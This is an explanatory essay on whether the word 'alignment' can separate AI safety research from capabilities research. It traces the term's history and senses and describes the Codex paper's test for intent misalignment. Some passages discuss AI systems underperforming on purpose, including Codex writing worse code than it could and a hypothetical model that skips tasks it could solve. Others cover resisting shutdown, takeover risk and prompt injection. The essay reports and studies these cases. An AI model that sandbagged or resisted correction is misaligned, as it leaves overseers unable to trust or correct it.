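# Is "alignment" too vague a word to separate AI safety work from capabilities work?

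## What do alignment, safety and capabilities mean, and why draw a line between them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment research aims to make AI systems act on people's intentions or values. Writers on AI risk usually contrast it with capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. They separate the two because they want alignment to advance ahead of capabilities. But training a language model to follow instructions, which is common work, is called both alignment and capabilities research.

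OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, treated training a model to follow instructions as alignment. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began with GPT-3, a model that had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet. They called such models misaligned with their users because predicting web text is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They then trained GPT-3 further on people's demonstrations and rankings of answers, to bring its behaviour closer to what users intend.

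Six months earlier, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021), from Google Research, had presented a similar exercise as a way to raise performance. The team trained a model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on more than 60 existing language datasets reworded as instructions. They tested it on types of task they had left out of this training, without giving it worked examples, and it beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

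The two projects differed in that OpenAI's team also wanted honest and harmless answers, and tested for them. But OpenAI's work can also be read as capabilities research. Richard Ngo (2026), who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, looks back on the field in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* and finds little to distinguish this line of papers from "what a prescient capabilities-maximizer would have been doing".

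### How developers make a language model

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as predictions or text. Developers train a modern language model instead of writing its rules by hand. They run it on a great many examples and keep adjusting its parameters so that its outputs improve against some measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped produce, describes two stages of training.

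In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples. A language model's task is to predict the next piece of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model", which has learned a great deal about language and the world. But it is often no use to someone who wants an answer, because it continues text and may follow a question with five more questions.

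Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers may train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards wanted outputs and penalises unwanted ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind OpenAI's instruction-following models, the reward comes from people's preferences. For mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers alternate between these techniques and testing until they are satisfied, then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window and content filters, to make a finished system.

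Research on post-training is hard to sort into safety and capabilities. Developers use post-training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests and stay within its instructions, but it also makes models more capable. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. They define "safety fine-tuning" as further training on additional data to make a model safer. It differs from other fine-tuning in its purpose and choice of data, so a better fine-tuning method can help both safety and capabilities work.

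### Capability, safety and existential risk

A capability is something an AI system can do. Bengio and colleagues' definition also includes how well the system can do it, and specifies "in specific conditions". The qualification matters because a system may have abilities that it does not show by default. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 could answer questions about computer code but needed more careful prompting than the version they had trained to follow instructions. Whether that training added a capability or uncovered one depends on how "capability" is defined.

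AI safety is work meant to reduce harm from AI, whether the harm comes from a malfunction or from a person misusing a system that works properly. Most people in the field count alignment as one part of safety, but a system can have one without the other. A model that helps its user design a weapon is doing what the user wants and is still unsafe. A model that pursues the wrong goal may be too weak to hurt anyone.

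Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as an AI's tendency to use its abilities in ways that go against people's intentions, values or norms. On this definition, capability would be what a system can do, and alignment would concern what it is inclined to do with its abilities. These are two properties of a system, but research may not divide the same way, because a single training run can change both.

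Much of the interest in alignment comes from concern about existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in a 2002 paper. His later *Existential Risk* defines it as a risk that could cause "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or drastically and permanently ruin that life's chances of developing well. AI could pose such a risk through loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

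In biology and arms control, "dual-use" describes research that can do good but that someone could also use to cause harm, for instance by making a weapon. In the argument over alignment, it means research that advances both safety and capabilities, whether or not anyone misuses it. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide aimed partly at capabilities researchers, treats this overlap as an opportunity and recommends projects that make progress on both.

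### The plan behind the sorting

Separating safety research from capabilities research serves a strategy called differential progress, which the EA Forum's *Differential progress* defines as hastening progress that reduces risk and delaying progress that increases it. Someone who thinks of AI as an ordinary useful technology has little reason to separate the two, because they would consider a method that makes a model both more obedient and more capable a good method.

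The idea goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). He offered it as an alternative to slowing all technology, which he argued would also hold back technologies that reduce risk. The philosopher Toby Ord took it up in *The Precipice* (2020). In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *Differential technological development*, he concedes that preventing a risky technology may be too difficult, and proposes speeding up protective technologies relative to it.

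Applied to AI, the argument is that advanced AI may be catastrophic, but too many companies and governments want it for anyone to stop it. On this view, the people who worry about it should try to have adequate safety methods ready before the dangerous systems arrive. Ngo summarises the alignment community's plan as "differentially advancing alignment over capabilities".

Let *C* be the number of years until AI is capable enough to be dangerous, and *S* the number of years until safety methods are good enough to deal with it. The plan works if *S* is smaller than *C*. A project that shortens *S* by *a* years and *C* by *c* years changes the margin, *C* − *S*, by *a* − *c*. A faster chip mostly shortens *C*. Dual-use research may shorten both, but nobody can tell from the finished paper how much it shortens either one.

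A project can also produce more safety results than capability results and still shrink the margin. Suppose the slowest part of the safety work is a chain of theoretical steps, each of which depends on the one before. Ten good safety results outside that chain then leave *S* unchanged. If the project that produced them also brought dangerous systems six months closer, it shrank the margin by six months, even though most of its results count as alignment.

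Ngo's earlier essay, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, accuses the alignment community of having mostly done the opposite of what it planned. In the comments, one reader asks how the balance would look if nobody had publicly attempted alignment research. Another suggests that capability was easier to advance, in which case a much better ratio may not have been feasible. These are fair objections to any confident verdict on the strategy, and they apply equally to a researcher's confidence that a particular project helps.

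Ngo draws a harsher conclusion from the same uncertainty. He argues that the future could go so many ways that a clever person can nearly always find one in which the work they already wanted to do helps. By his account, the test of differential impact began as a background consideration, and people relied on it much more as the field adopted the habits of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Ngo was a participant and regrets part of his own record. His account is good evidence of how people inside the companies argued, but weaker evidence of how their research affected the margin.

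Both premises of the plan are disputed. People who campaign for a pause in AI development reject the premise that nobody can stop it. Others have come to think the danger is smaller than it looked. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, and that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Even a 5–8% chance of extinction would justify some effort to work out which research helps.

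### What people decide by it

Researchers use the distinction between alignment and capabilities to choose jobs. Ngo recalls that in 2021, when OpenAI was building WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, a senior colleague gave reasons to see it as an alignment project, roughly that a model able to look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who had come to work on alignment joined the project, and WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

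Funders face the same choice. One commenter on Ngo's earlier essay cites writers who think Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, left the world worse off by funding OpenAI and other "safety" work. The worry about publishing a result is that it then helps everyone. Ngo thinks OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which described how models improve with size and data, did a lot to persuade academic researchers that human-level AI was plausible. He is unsure whether to count that against the paper.

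Companies receive public credit for their alignment research, which helps them recruit. Ngo wants people to judge how honestly the field discusses its record before they decide "who to work for, who to fund, and who to affiliate with". More recently, companies have also had to decide how to allocate access to AI systems, which now do part of the research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* argues that the order in which AI automates different kinds of research matters, and that companies should favour safety research when they grant access. To do that, a company has to be able to tell safety research from other research.

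### Three complaints

Critics of the word "alignment" tend to make three complaints at once. Ngo's essay contains all of them, sometimes within a page.

One problem with the word "alignment" is that it has several definitions. It can mean value alignment (the system's objectives match human values), intent alignment (the system is trying to do what its operator wants, whether or not it succeeds) or outcome alignment (running the system leads to good results). Ouyang and colleagues specified that their procedure fitted GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. Readers who saw only the word "aligning" could easily assume that it meant human values in general. If this were the only problem, writers could solve it by stating which sense they meant.

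A deeper complaint is that the boundary stays blurry however alignment is defined. Even if it means only intent alignment, training a model to follow instructions makes it both more likely to do what its user asks and better at a range of tasks. The overlap also varies with model size. When Wei and colleagues repeated their instruction training on models of different sizes, scores on unfamiliar tasks rose substantially in the two largest and fell in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. The method improved capabilities at one scale and reduced them at another, so no single label for it could have been right at both.

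People also misuse the label by presenting capability gains as safety progress, intentionally or not, which is called "safetywashing". Ngo finds it absurd that Anthropic, another leading AI company, described building the predecessor of its commercial model Claude as tackling alignment directly, though he adds that he does not know which of the researchers sincerely believed it. Mislabeling is a separate problem from vagueness, because people can mislabel their work even where the boundary is sharp, and can be honest about work that no one could classify.

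Each complaint therefore has to be judged on its own evidence. Finding out what writers have meant by "alignment" requires reading their work. Whether alignment can be separated from capability is partly a question of logic and partly a question for experiment. A charge of misuse depends on what particular people and companies said and did, and on what they stood to gain.

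## How did "alignment" come to have several meanings?

"Alignment" has several meanings because people adopted it for different problems, and nobody had the authority to choose between them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, started using the term at the end of 2014, as did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop RLHF, gave it a narrower definition in 2018. Companies that trained language models later applied it to much of their post-training.

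### Who used the word first

MIRI used to call its subject "Friendly AI". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom instead used the term "the control problem" for the question of how the builders of a superintelligent system can control what it does.

In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI say that a 2014 paper from their own group introduced the term "AI alignment problem". They mean *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), which MIRI released in October 2014, before its formal publication. The paper is about how to build an AI that will not resist when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. Its opening sections describe an ideal system as "in a deep sense aligned with its programmers' motivations", but "aligned" is an ordinary adjective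 there, not the name of a problem. MIRI still called the subject "Friendly AI research" when it announced the paper on 18 October in *New paper* (2014).

Four weeks later, on 14 November, Russell wrote of "the value alignment problem" in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). On 23 December, MIRI released a research agenda called "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". MIRI's accompanying post, *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), quotes the agenda's definition of an aligned system as a smarter-than-human system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals".

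A contributor to the forum discussion *Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"?* also traces the term to Russell's essay. The contributor found a 2002 conference paper on "value alignment" by Shapiro and Shachter, but it had only 18 citations, and Russell may never have read it.

Publication dates suggest that Russell used the phrase first and that MIRI made the first attempt to define "aligned" as a technical term. But Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, recalls that MIRI and Russell coordinated to introduce the new name. If so, the order of publication reveals little about who thought of it.

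### Value, intent and outcome alignment

Russell was writing about systems that maximise a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes. Researchers had worked hard on better ways to maximise the score but had mostly left the choice of formula to others. If the formula leaves out something people care about, a powerful system may sacrifice that thing completely for a slightly higher score. In another essay for the website Edge, Russell wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions".

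Russell's remedy was to have machines learn what people want by watching them. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns that the owner wants coffee in the morning, without coming to want coffee itself. This is value alignment, in which the system's objectives match human values. He thought that a mismatch could end humanity if machines became more capable than people. He also wanted the research for household robots and self-driving cars, so the term covered ordinary machines from the start.

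The word "value" also caused confusion, because some critics thought Russell was claiming that scientists like him should decide which morals a machine has. He explained in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* that he meant "value" in the economist's sense, which covers how much someone wants anything at all, and that "preferences" is a better word. He wanted machines to give him "the right pizza" and not "accidentally destroy the human race".

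MIRI's definition was narrower than Russell's in that it applied only to systems smarter than people. It was also more demanding, because a system that faithfully served a foolish owner would match that owner's preferences but might not pursue "beneficial" goals. In 2016 MIRI retitled its agenda to distinguish it from a second one, on "Value Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", though both titles still used a form of "align".

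Christiano adopted the word later and somewhat reluctantly. He had been using "AI control" to mean getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants, and had kept "the alignment problem" for building systems that share human values. In 2017 Bensinger and others at MIRI suggested that he use "alignment" as a synonym for Bostrom's control problem. He agreed and renamed his blog. On 7 April 2018 he published *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano 2018), which defines an AI, *A*, as aligned with an operator, *H*, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do".

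Christiano compared such a system to a human assistant who is doing their best. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction or overlook a side effect and still be aligned, because the definition is meant to cover motives and leave out knowledge and ability. For example, an assistant might buy apples for *H*, believing that *H* likes them, when *H* prefers oranges. Philosophers distinguish two readings of "trying to do what H wants". On the *de re* reading, the assistant must be trying to do the particular thing *H* wants, which is to get oranges, so the assistant doesn't qualify. On the *de dicto* reading, which Christiano intended, the assistant must aim to do what *H* wants, whatever that turns out to be, so the assistant qualifies despite the mistake.

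Christiano later told the podcast AXRP (2021) that "intent alignment" was the more specific name for this. Unlike Bostrom's control problem, it excludes methods that leave the AI's aims unchanged, such as locking it in a secure box. Christiano also called his definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. A system is not necessarily trying to achieve whatever its training rewarded. Evolution rewarded reproduction, but people do not spend their lives trying to have as many children as possible. He found "what H wants" even harder to define, and considered working out its meaning part of the problem.

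Yudkowsky's definition was the broadest. On Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, he used "AI alignment" for all research into building very advanced AI systems so that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world". Writers now call this outcome alignment. It covers giving systems good aims and any other technical method of bringing about a good result.

The three senses give different verdicts on the same system:

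| Case | Value alignment | Intent alignment | Outcome alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant buys apples for an owner who prefers oranges | Not fully: it has one preference wrong | Yes | No, though little harm results |
| A system loyally helps its owner commit fraud | No, if the standard is humanity's values | Yes | No |
| A hostile system does useful work because its makers have confined it | No | No | Yes, while the confinement holds |

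### How machine learning took up the word

Only a small community used the term until about 2018. According to the chronology in *Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"?*, it spread more widely when the researcher Rohin Shah put it in the title of a newsletter in April of that year and a new website, the Alignment Forum, adopted it in July. Wikipedia's editors replaced "motivation control" with "alignment" in April 2020, and Brian Christian's popular book *The Alignment Problem* came out that October. Russell, who had the best claim to the phrase, had meanwhile largely stopped using it, moving first to "provably beneficial AI" and then to "the problem of control". Most of those who used it had picked it up at least partly from MIRI.

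Researchers at DeepMind brought the term into machine learning in November 2018 with *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They defined the "agent alignment problem" as how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". This sounds like Christiano's definition from seven months earlier, but DeepMind's concerns behaviour, and its researchers wanted agents that would robustly achieve what the user intends. An agent that tries hard to do what the user wants and fails is aligned by Christiano's definition but not by DeepMind's. A month later, Carroll (2018) surveyed the literature in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* and found no single accepted definition, though Christiano's had gained some following.

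GPT-3 then made alignment a practical matter. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, David Krueger (2026), a machine learning researcher who works on existential risk, recalls that most of his colleagues had previously thought it silly to talk about an AI's goals. GPT-3 could do many tasks, but only if users phrased a request as text to be continued. Given "Strawberry -> Fraise" and "Orange -> Orange", it would complete "Apple ->" with "Pomme". Further training got it to translate when simply asked. OpenAI called that training alignment, and the term remained in use.

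In Krueger's account, researchers then began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want, when it had meant getting them to *want* to do it. His description of the shift is fair, but he dates it too late. DeepMind already defined alignment in terms of behaviour in 2018, before GPT-3 existed. Language models changed how many people had a use for the word and what kind of work those people did.

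### An empty signifier

*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) examined what researchers had asked for when they collected examples of human preferences to train models on. The title refers to the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of an empty signifier, a word that people with different aims can unite behind because it has no fixed meaning. Laclau thought such words also sustain power, because they let one group present its particular aims as everybody's.

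According to Kirk and colleagues, hardly anyone objects to aligning AI with human values because the phrase does not yet commit anyone to anything. A footnote in their paper lists what different authors have wanted to align AI with, including people's standards, wants, motives, goals, intents and expectations, as well as norms of communication. Some chose preferences, which could mean those that people reveal by their choices, those they state, or those they would have under ideal conditions. Others meant the avoidance of suffering or of existential risk.

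People who make a dataset have to make "alignment" more concrete, because they must tell the annotators (the people who rate or write the answers) what to look for. Kirk and colleagues sort datasets by two decisions. The first is whether annotators judge something *broad*, such as which answer is better, or *specific* traits, such as honesty. The second is whether the makers define those terms in detailed guidelines (a *prescriptive* approach) or let each annotator interpret them (a *descriptive* approach).

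Kirk and colleagues class a widely used 2022 dataset from Anthropic as specific and descriptive. Anthropic named the traits it wanted, helpfulness and harmlessness, but did not define them and mostly let its crowdworkers decide what they meant. Kirk and colleagues object that Anthropic did not account for who those workers were. Google, by contrast, named safety as a trait for one of its dialogue models and defined it by objectives drawn from the company's own AI principles. The broadest and least defined case Kirk and colleagues found was a study that asked annotators how far they agreed that a text was "aligned with the human value".

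Kirk and colleagues ask researchers to say which quadrant they are in, while accepting that the boundaries are rough, and don't recommend one quadrant over another. They expect people to disagree less about extreme cases, because annotators will assume without being told that a model should not seek to kill anyone.

The scheme helps identify whose judgement went into a model. It does not show whether the result is value, intent or outcome alignment, because a model can learn to produce answers that annotators prefer without any change in what it is trying to do, if it is trying to do anything. The charge that the word is "empty" also fits only part of the history. Russell, MIRI and Christiano had each given it a definite meaning, but those meanings conflicted. The charge fits better with later papers that appealed to "human values" in the introduction and then collected annotators' preferences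 between pairs of summaries.

### Whose fault was it?

As the term spread, some people who worried about extinction complained that AI companies had taken "alignment", which had meant making sure that AI does not kill everyone, and reduced it to making chatbots obedient.

Christiano disagrees and says the word never meant only that. Russell's value alignment, MIRI's beneficial goals and Bostrom's control problem were all broader than preventing extinction. The person he was answering conceded the point about definitions, but maintained that talk of alignment on LessWrong, where much of this discussion took place, had usually been about existential risk. Both can be right, since the early texts support Christiano on the definitions, and Krueger, who was there, remembers people using "alignment" as a name for the community and for any technical work meant to keep AI from destroying humanity.

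Christiano puts much of the blame on Yudkowsky's definition, which he considers terrible. Under that definition, practically anything might count as alignment, because whether work helps produce good outcomes is a complicated question of fact and ethics. He thinks people should define the problem they want to work on and then argue that it matters, because defining alignment as whatever really matters invites everyone else to argue about the word.

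Bensinger explains MIRI's choice differently. "Friendly AI" had always been meant to cover the full technical problem of making powerful systems safe and possible to aim. But the name suggested that the only difficulty was giving a machine kind values, so MIRI wanted a more neutral word with less content. Russell and Christiano had something narrower in mind, and MIRI failed to coordinate with them. Bensinger calls the result a "namespace collision", a programmer's term for two things that end up with the same name. He has given up on uniform usage and recommends saying "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" where the difference matters.

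He still thinks the broad concept is useful enough to need a word. In his view, a precise technical problem captures what people want from AI only roughly at best, so researchers who focus only on that problem may solve it without achieving the larger goal. He also denies that "alignment" obviously refers to intentions. Two countries can be aligned because their circumstances happen to coincide, and an engineer can align the parts of a machine that has no goals. One critic replied that it would be odd to call an AI aligned if it wanted to murder everyone but could not get away with it.

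MIRI's own text counts somewhat against Bensinger here. Its 2014 definition described an aligned system as one that "pursues" certain "goals", which a reader would naturally take to be about what the system is trying to achieve. But the agenda also listed the challenge of building systems that help their programmers correct mistakes, which goes beyond choosing good goals. Readers interpreted the document both ways, and it could support either reading.

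Christiano has the stronger case for anyone trying to sort research. If alignment research is whatever makes good outcomes more likely, nobody can tell whether a project qualifies until they know its effects, which are disputed. A comment on *Don't call it AI alignment* goes further and defends the term as a name for "the technical side of differentially producing good outcomes from AI". Under that definition, all alignment research advances differential progress, so a funder cannot use the term to find out which projects do so. Bensinger's argument is about keeping researchers' attention on results, and it can be sound even if outcome alignment is useless for sorting research.

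*What does it mean for an AGI to be "safe"?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) preferred "alignment" to "safety", because "safety" can suggest that a harmless but useless system would be a success, but it expected "alignment" to need replacing soon. Others gave up on the word and protested with the intentionally clumsy term "AI notkilleveryoneism", for work on preventing an AI from deliberately killing everyone. Christiano was sympathetic to the term, but not to the complaints about linguistic drift that went with it.

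### Six problems with one name

Peli Grietzer wrote for the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation that studies AI together with the institutions that build and use it. Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'*, argues that the mistake is to think there is a single alignment problem. He lists six problems, each of which at least some people call by that name:

- P1: preventing AI agents from taking over because they have developed aims of their own
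- P2: making an AI's reasoning or information processing intelligible to people
- P3: making AI good at solving problems as its user or designer specifies them
- P4: ensuring that AI strengthens human agency and does not erode it
- P5: getting advanced AI agents to learn a human utility function
- P6: ensuring that AI leads to good long-term outcomes for society as a whole

Anyone who uses "the alignment problem" to mean one of these is assuming something about the other five, usually without saying so. Grietzer's example is a familiar dispute over P3, reliability. Many machine learning researchers consider steady progress on reliability to be alignment work, while researchers who worry about P1, takeover, dismiss it as capabilities research under a safety label. Grietzer thinks each side should explain how it believes reliability affects the risk of takeover, a question that evidence might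 help answer.

Grietzer spends most of the essay on an assumption he associates with Russell's university, that the whole set reduces to P5. In what he calls the Berkeley Model, an advanced AI either has learned human values, and things go well, or has not, and will try to take over. He doubts both claims. People treat their friends well without fully knowing what they value, so learning a person's values may not be necessary. It is also not sufficient, because a system can understand human values without caring about them. He adds that the systems likely to have the most influence soon will combine a model with its training, its interface and its users' habits, and that it is unclear where the values would be in such a mixture.

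One reader answered that broad labels are useful. Someone who says "I study ethics" might be designing a system for allocating donated organs or arguing about whether moral claims can be true, but the listener has still learned something, and "AI alignment" is narrower than "ethics". A second reader doubted that all six problems are called "alignment". P2, for example, is usually called interpretability. He objected most to using the word for P3, arguing that a tool without goals, such as an axe, cannot be aligned with its user because it cannot share the user's goals. He wanted writers to be more specific but saw no need to replace the word.

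The comparison with ethics works when "alignment" names a field, but not when it is used to give a verdict. People call models aligned and talk about solving alignment, but they don't report a product's ethics as a percentage or say that a laboratory is about to solve ethics. Someone replying in the same discussion agreed that a name for the whole family would be useful, but said the problem was that people were talking past one another. They cited a workshop at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, that used "alignment" mostly to mean P3.

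The readers also argued about "notkilleveryoneism", which the second had recommended as the best available name for P1. Another reader thought the name would do harm, because journalists read LessWrong and would be less likely to take the danger seriously if the people most worried about it gave it a silly name. He preferred "AI as an extinction risk".

### Definitions in 2025 and 2026

Recent writers tend to begin by saying what they mean by alignment, but their definitions still differ. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) holds that alignment consists of "robust reasonable compliance" and has nothing to do with loving humanity. This definition rejects value alignment in favour of something closer to following instructions, though "reasonable" leaves room for a system to refuse some of them.

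In the first essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the alignment problem by what people could do if they solved it. He starts with two goals, Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding a "loss of control" scenario, in which AI systems that seek power against the wishes of their users and designers become the dominant actors on the planet. Benefits means having access to the main good things superintelligent AI could do. People fail at alignment if they fail at Safety. They solve it if they achieve both goals, have built superintelligent agents, and can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities.

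This leaves several ways not to fail. People *avoid* the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, and so far they haven't built any. They *handle* it if they build such agents and stay safe, but can use them only for a few tasks or under severe restrictions. Carlsmith also does not require that a solution work for still more powerful systems, that it last forever, or that the AI's motives be perfect.

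Carlsmith's definition refers to results, but it is much narrower than outcome alignment. A dictatorship that had safe access to superintelligent AI and used it to oppress people would have solved the alignment problem in his sense. People choosing to hand power to AI systems would not count as a loss of control. His definition also includes access to the systems' capabilities, so some progress towards solving the problem as he defines it is progress in making AI useful.

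In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, the first of two essays on the confusion between these terms, Krueger recalls that a researcher recently told him "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". He thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. Around 2015, researchers had broadened "AI safety" to include problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing, partly to make the subject respectable, while "alignment" referred to the danger from superintelligence. Krueger's 2021 doctoral thesis described "alignment" as the term more specific to existential risk. Since then, the two terms' reputations have roughly reversed.

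In the second essay, Krueger distinguishes alignment from assurance, his term for being able to tell whether a system is aligned. A developer who says a model is aligned usually means that it seems aligned to them. He also points out that alignment comes in degrees and that nobody knows what degree is enough. Even a perfectly aligned system might serve a company that cares only about profit. He thinks all of these confusions make the situation look better than it is.

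Krueger also distinguishes intent alignment from value alignment, but he defines intent alignment as "the AI behaves as intended". Christiano, who popularized the term, used it to mean that the AI is *trying* to do what its operator wants, so an AI that made an honest mistake could still be intent-aligned. Some people use "outcome alignment" to mean achieving what the operator wanted, and others use it to mean achieving what is good. A writer who follows Bensinger's advice and adds the adjective therefore still has to define the term.

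## Can a definition separate alignment from capability inside a model?

A definition can separate alignment from capability if it concerns what a system is trying to do. Under a definition based on what the system achieves, nearly any gain in ability counts as a gain in alignment. Researchers have turned "trying" into tests they can run on real models, and have found that some models perform worse than they could. But the tests depend on knowing what a model could do, which is hard to establish. They also classify a model's failures, which is different from classifying research.

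### The chess objection

*Alignment and capabilities*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, raises a simple objection to the distinction. Programmers want their chess program to win, so one that wins more games is both more capable and closer to what they intend.

The objection applies to any definition that refers to results, and such definitions are still being proposed. In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) set three conditions for an AI agent's action. It must accomplish what the user intended, stay within the authority the user granted, and not be controlled by instructions an attacker has inserted. An agent that isn't competent enough to finish the task fails the first condition, so under this definition making it more competent makes it more aligned. Li and Zhao count competence because refusing a legitimate request is also a failure. That is sensible for judging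 a product, but it doesn't separate alignment from capability. Their definition also depends partly on facts outside the model, because the model may never see what the user permitted.

Intent alignment withstands the objection because it concerns motives, not ability. Suppose one chess program searches five moves ahead and another searches fifteen. The second wins more games, but both play the best move they can find. To be misaligned, a program would have to find the winning move and play a different one. That might happen if its training had accidentally rewarded long games, so it put off a checkmate it had seen. Its makers could then improve its results without teaching it any more chess.

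Intent alignment is not wholly independent of capability, because a system needs some ability before the question of alignment applies to it. It is a little odd to describe a chess program as trying to do anything. In *Chess bots do not have goals*, a member of MIRI's staff doubts that "alignment" is a useful word for small, specialised systems, because it makes very different cases easy to confuse. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano also accepted that if an assistant cannot even recognise its operator or communicate with them, it may be meaningless to ask whether it is aligned with them.

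### The test in the Codex paper

Jan Leike, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's instruction-following models, drew a similar line on his blog. *What is the alignment problem?* defines a system as capable if it *could* do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. Any failure must then come from a lack of capability, a lack of alignment, or both. To illustrate how hard these are to tell apart, Leike describes a customer service worker who doesn't answer a question. The worker may not know the answer, or the employer may have told them not to give it, and the customer can't easily find out which. Showing that a system is misaligned requires showing that it could have done better, and Leike says this is why he used to lump the two problems together.

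*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a model called Codex, has an appendix that tries to supply the missing proof. Codex was a version of GPT that OpenAI had trained further on public computer code. The appendix considers a case in which the user would prefer output *A* and the model gives output *B*. The model is "intent misaligned" if two conditions hold:

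- it is capable of giving *A*
- it is capable of telling situations in which the user wants *A* from situations in which the user wants *B*

"Capable" here includes abilities that the model does not normally show. Researchers can demonstrate such an ability through elicitation, which means bringing it out with a better prompt, fine-tuning on far less data than the model saw in pretraining, or direct changes to the model's internals. They can also point to another task the model performs that requires the ability.

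OpenAI's team applied the test to buggy code. They started with 158 programming problems, each with automatic checks for a correct answer, and wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 of them. Typical bugs were a count that was off by one or a single mistyped character. Before giving Codex a new problem, they showed it three examples with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or no examples. In some runs they also told it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

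Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the difference grew with model size. The instruction helped only a little. Codex's results after correct examples showed that it could do better, so the team concluded that it was misaligned. Codex had learned to continue a file the way its training data would, and code that follows buggy code tends to have bugs too. The team therefore thought Codex was better described as "trying" to continue the text than as trying to help.

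The experiment measured only the first condition. For the second, the team assumed they could easily have fine-tuned Codex to recognise the instruction. They also considered a rival explanation, that buggy examples are unusual enough to confuse the model. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because the public code in its training data is full of such bugs. Both judgements are reasonable, but a sceptic could reject either. Codex is long out of date, and the experiment is now interesting for its method.

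The test also has a weakness that better experiments would not remove. Elicitation is supposed to reveal an ability, not create one. Fine-tuning on a hundred examples probably reveals an existing ability, while fine-tuning on a billion probably creates a new one, but the appendix sets no boundary between them. The conditions are also sufficient for misalignment but not necessary, so a model that doesn't meet them may still be misaligned in a way the test cannot detect.

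### Two models with the same score

The test adds information that an ordinary score leaves out. Suppose model A can solve 60% of a set of tasks and always tries, while model B can solve 90% but tries on only two thirds of those. Both would get an ordinary score of 60%, even though model B can solve more of the tasks.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it can solve | 60% | 90% |
| Tasks it tries to solve | All | Two thirds |
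| Ordinary score | 60% | 60% |
| Score after elicitation | 60% | 90% |
| Gap | 0 points | 30 points |

Let *c* be the share of tasks a model can solve and *t* the share it tries. If the model is equally likely to try easy and hard tasks, its ordinary score is *c* × *t*, which for B is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. Perfect elicitation raises *t* to 1, so the score becomes *c*. The gap between the two scores is *c* × (1 − *t*), which is 0 for A, because it fails only tasks it can't do, and 0.3 for B, because it doesn't try a third of the tasks it could do.

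The formula also shows that the gap is an imperfect measure of alignment, because the gap grows with ability even when willingness stays the same. If B's developers raise its ability to 99% and it still tries on two thirds of the tasks, its score rises to 66% and its gap widens to 33 points. This could explain part of the widening that OpenAI saw in larger versions of Codex. The ratio of the ordinary score to the elicited score avoids this problem because it stays at two thirds.

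Unreliable models are harder to deal with. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a made-up model that attempts ten tasks four times each. In one version it solves nine of them every time, and in another it solves the same nine on some attempts but none of them on all four. It can do nine tasks in both versions, but in the second it can't be relied on for any of them. Now add a Model C to the invented example. It always tries, and it can solve 90% of the tasks, but it succeeds on only two thirds of its attempts at them. It also scores 60%, and letting it try repeatedly and keeping the best answer raises that to about 90%. C has the same gap as B and nothing wrong with its motives, so only the second condition in the Codex test can distinguish them. B's failures should change when researchers change what it is told or whom it is working for, while C's should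 stay scattered.

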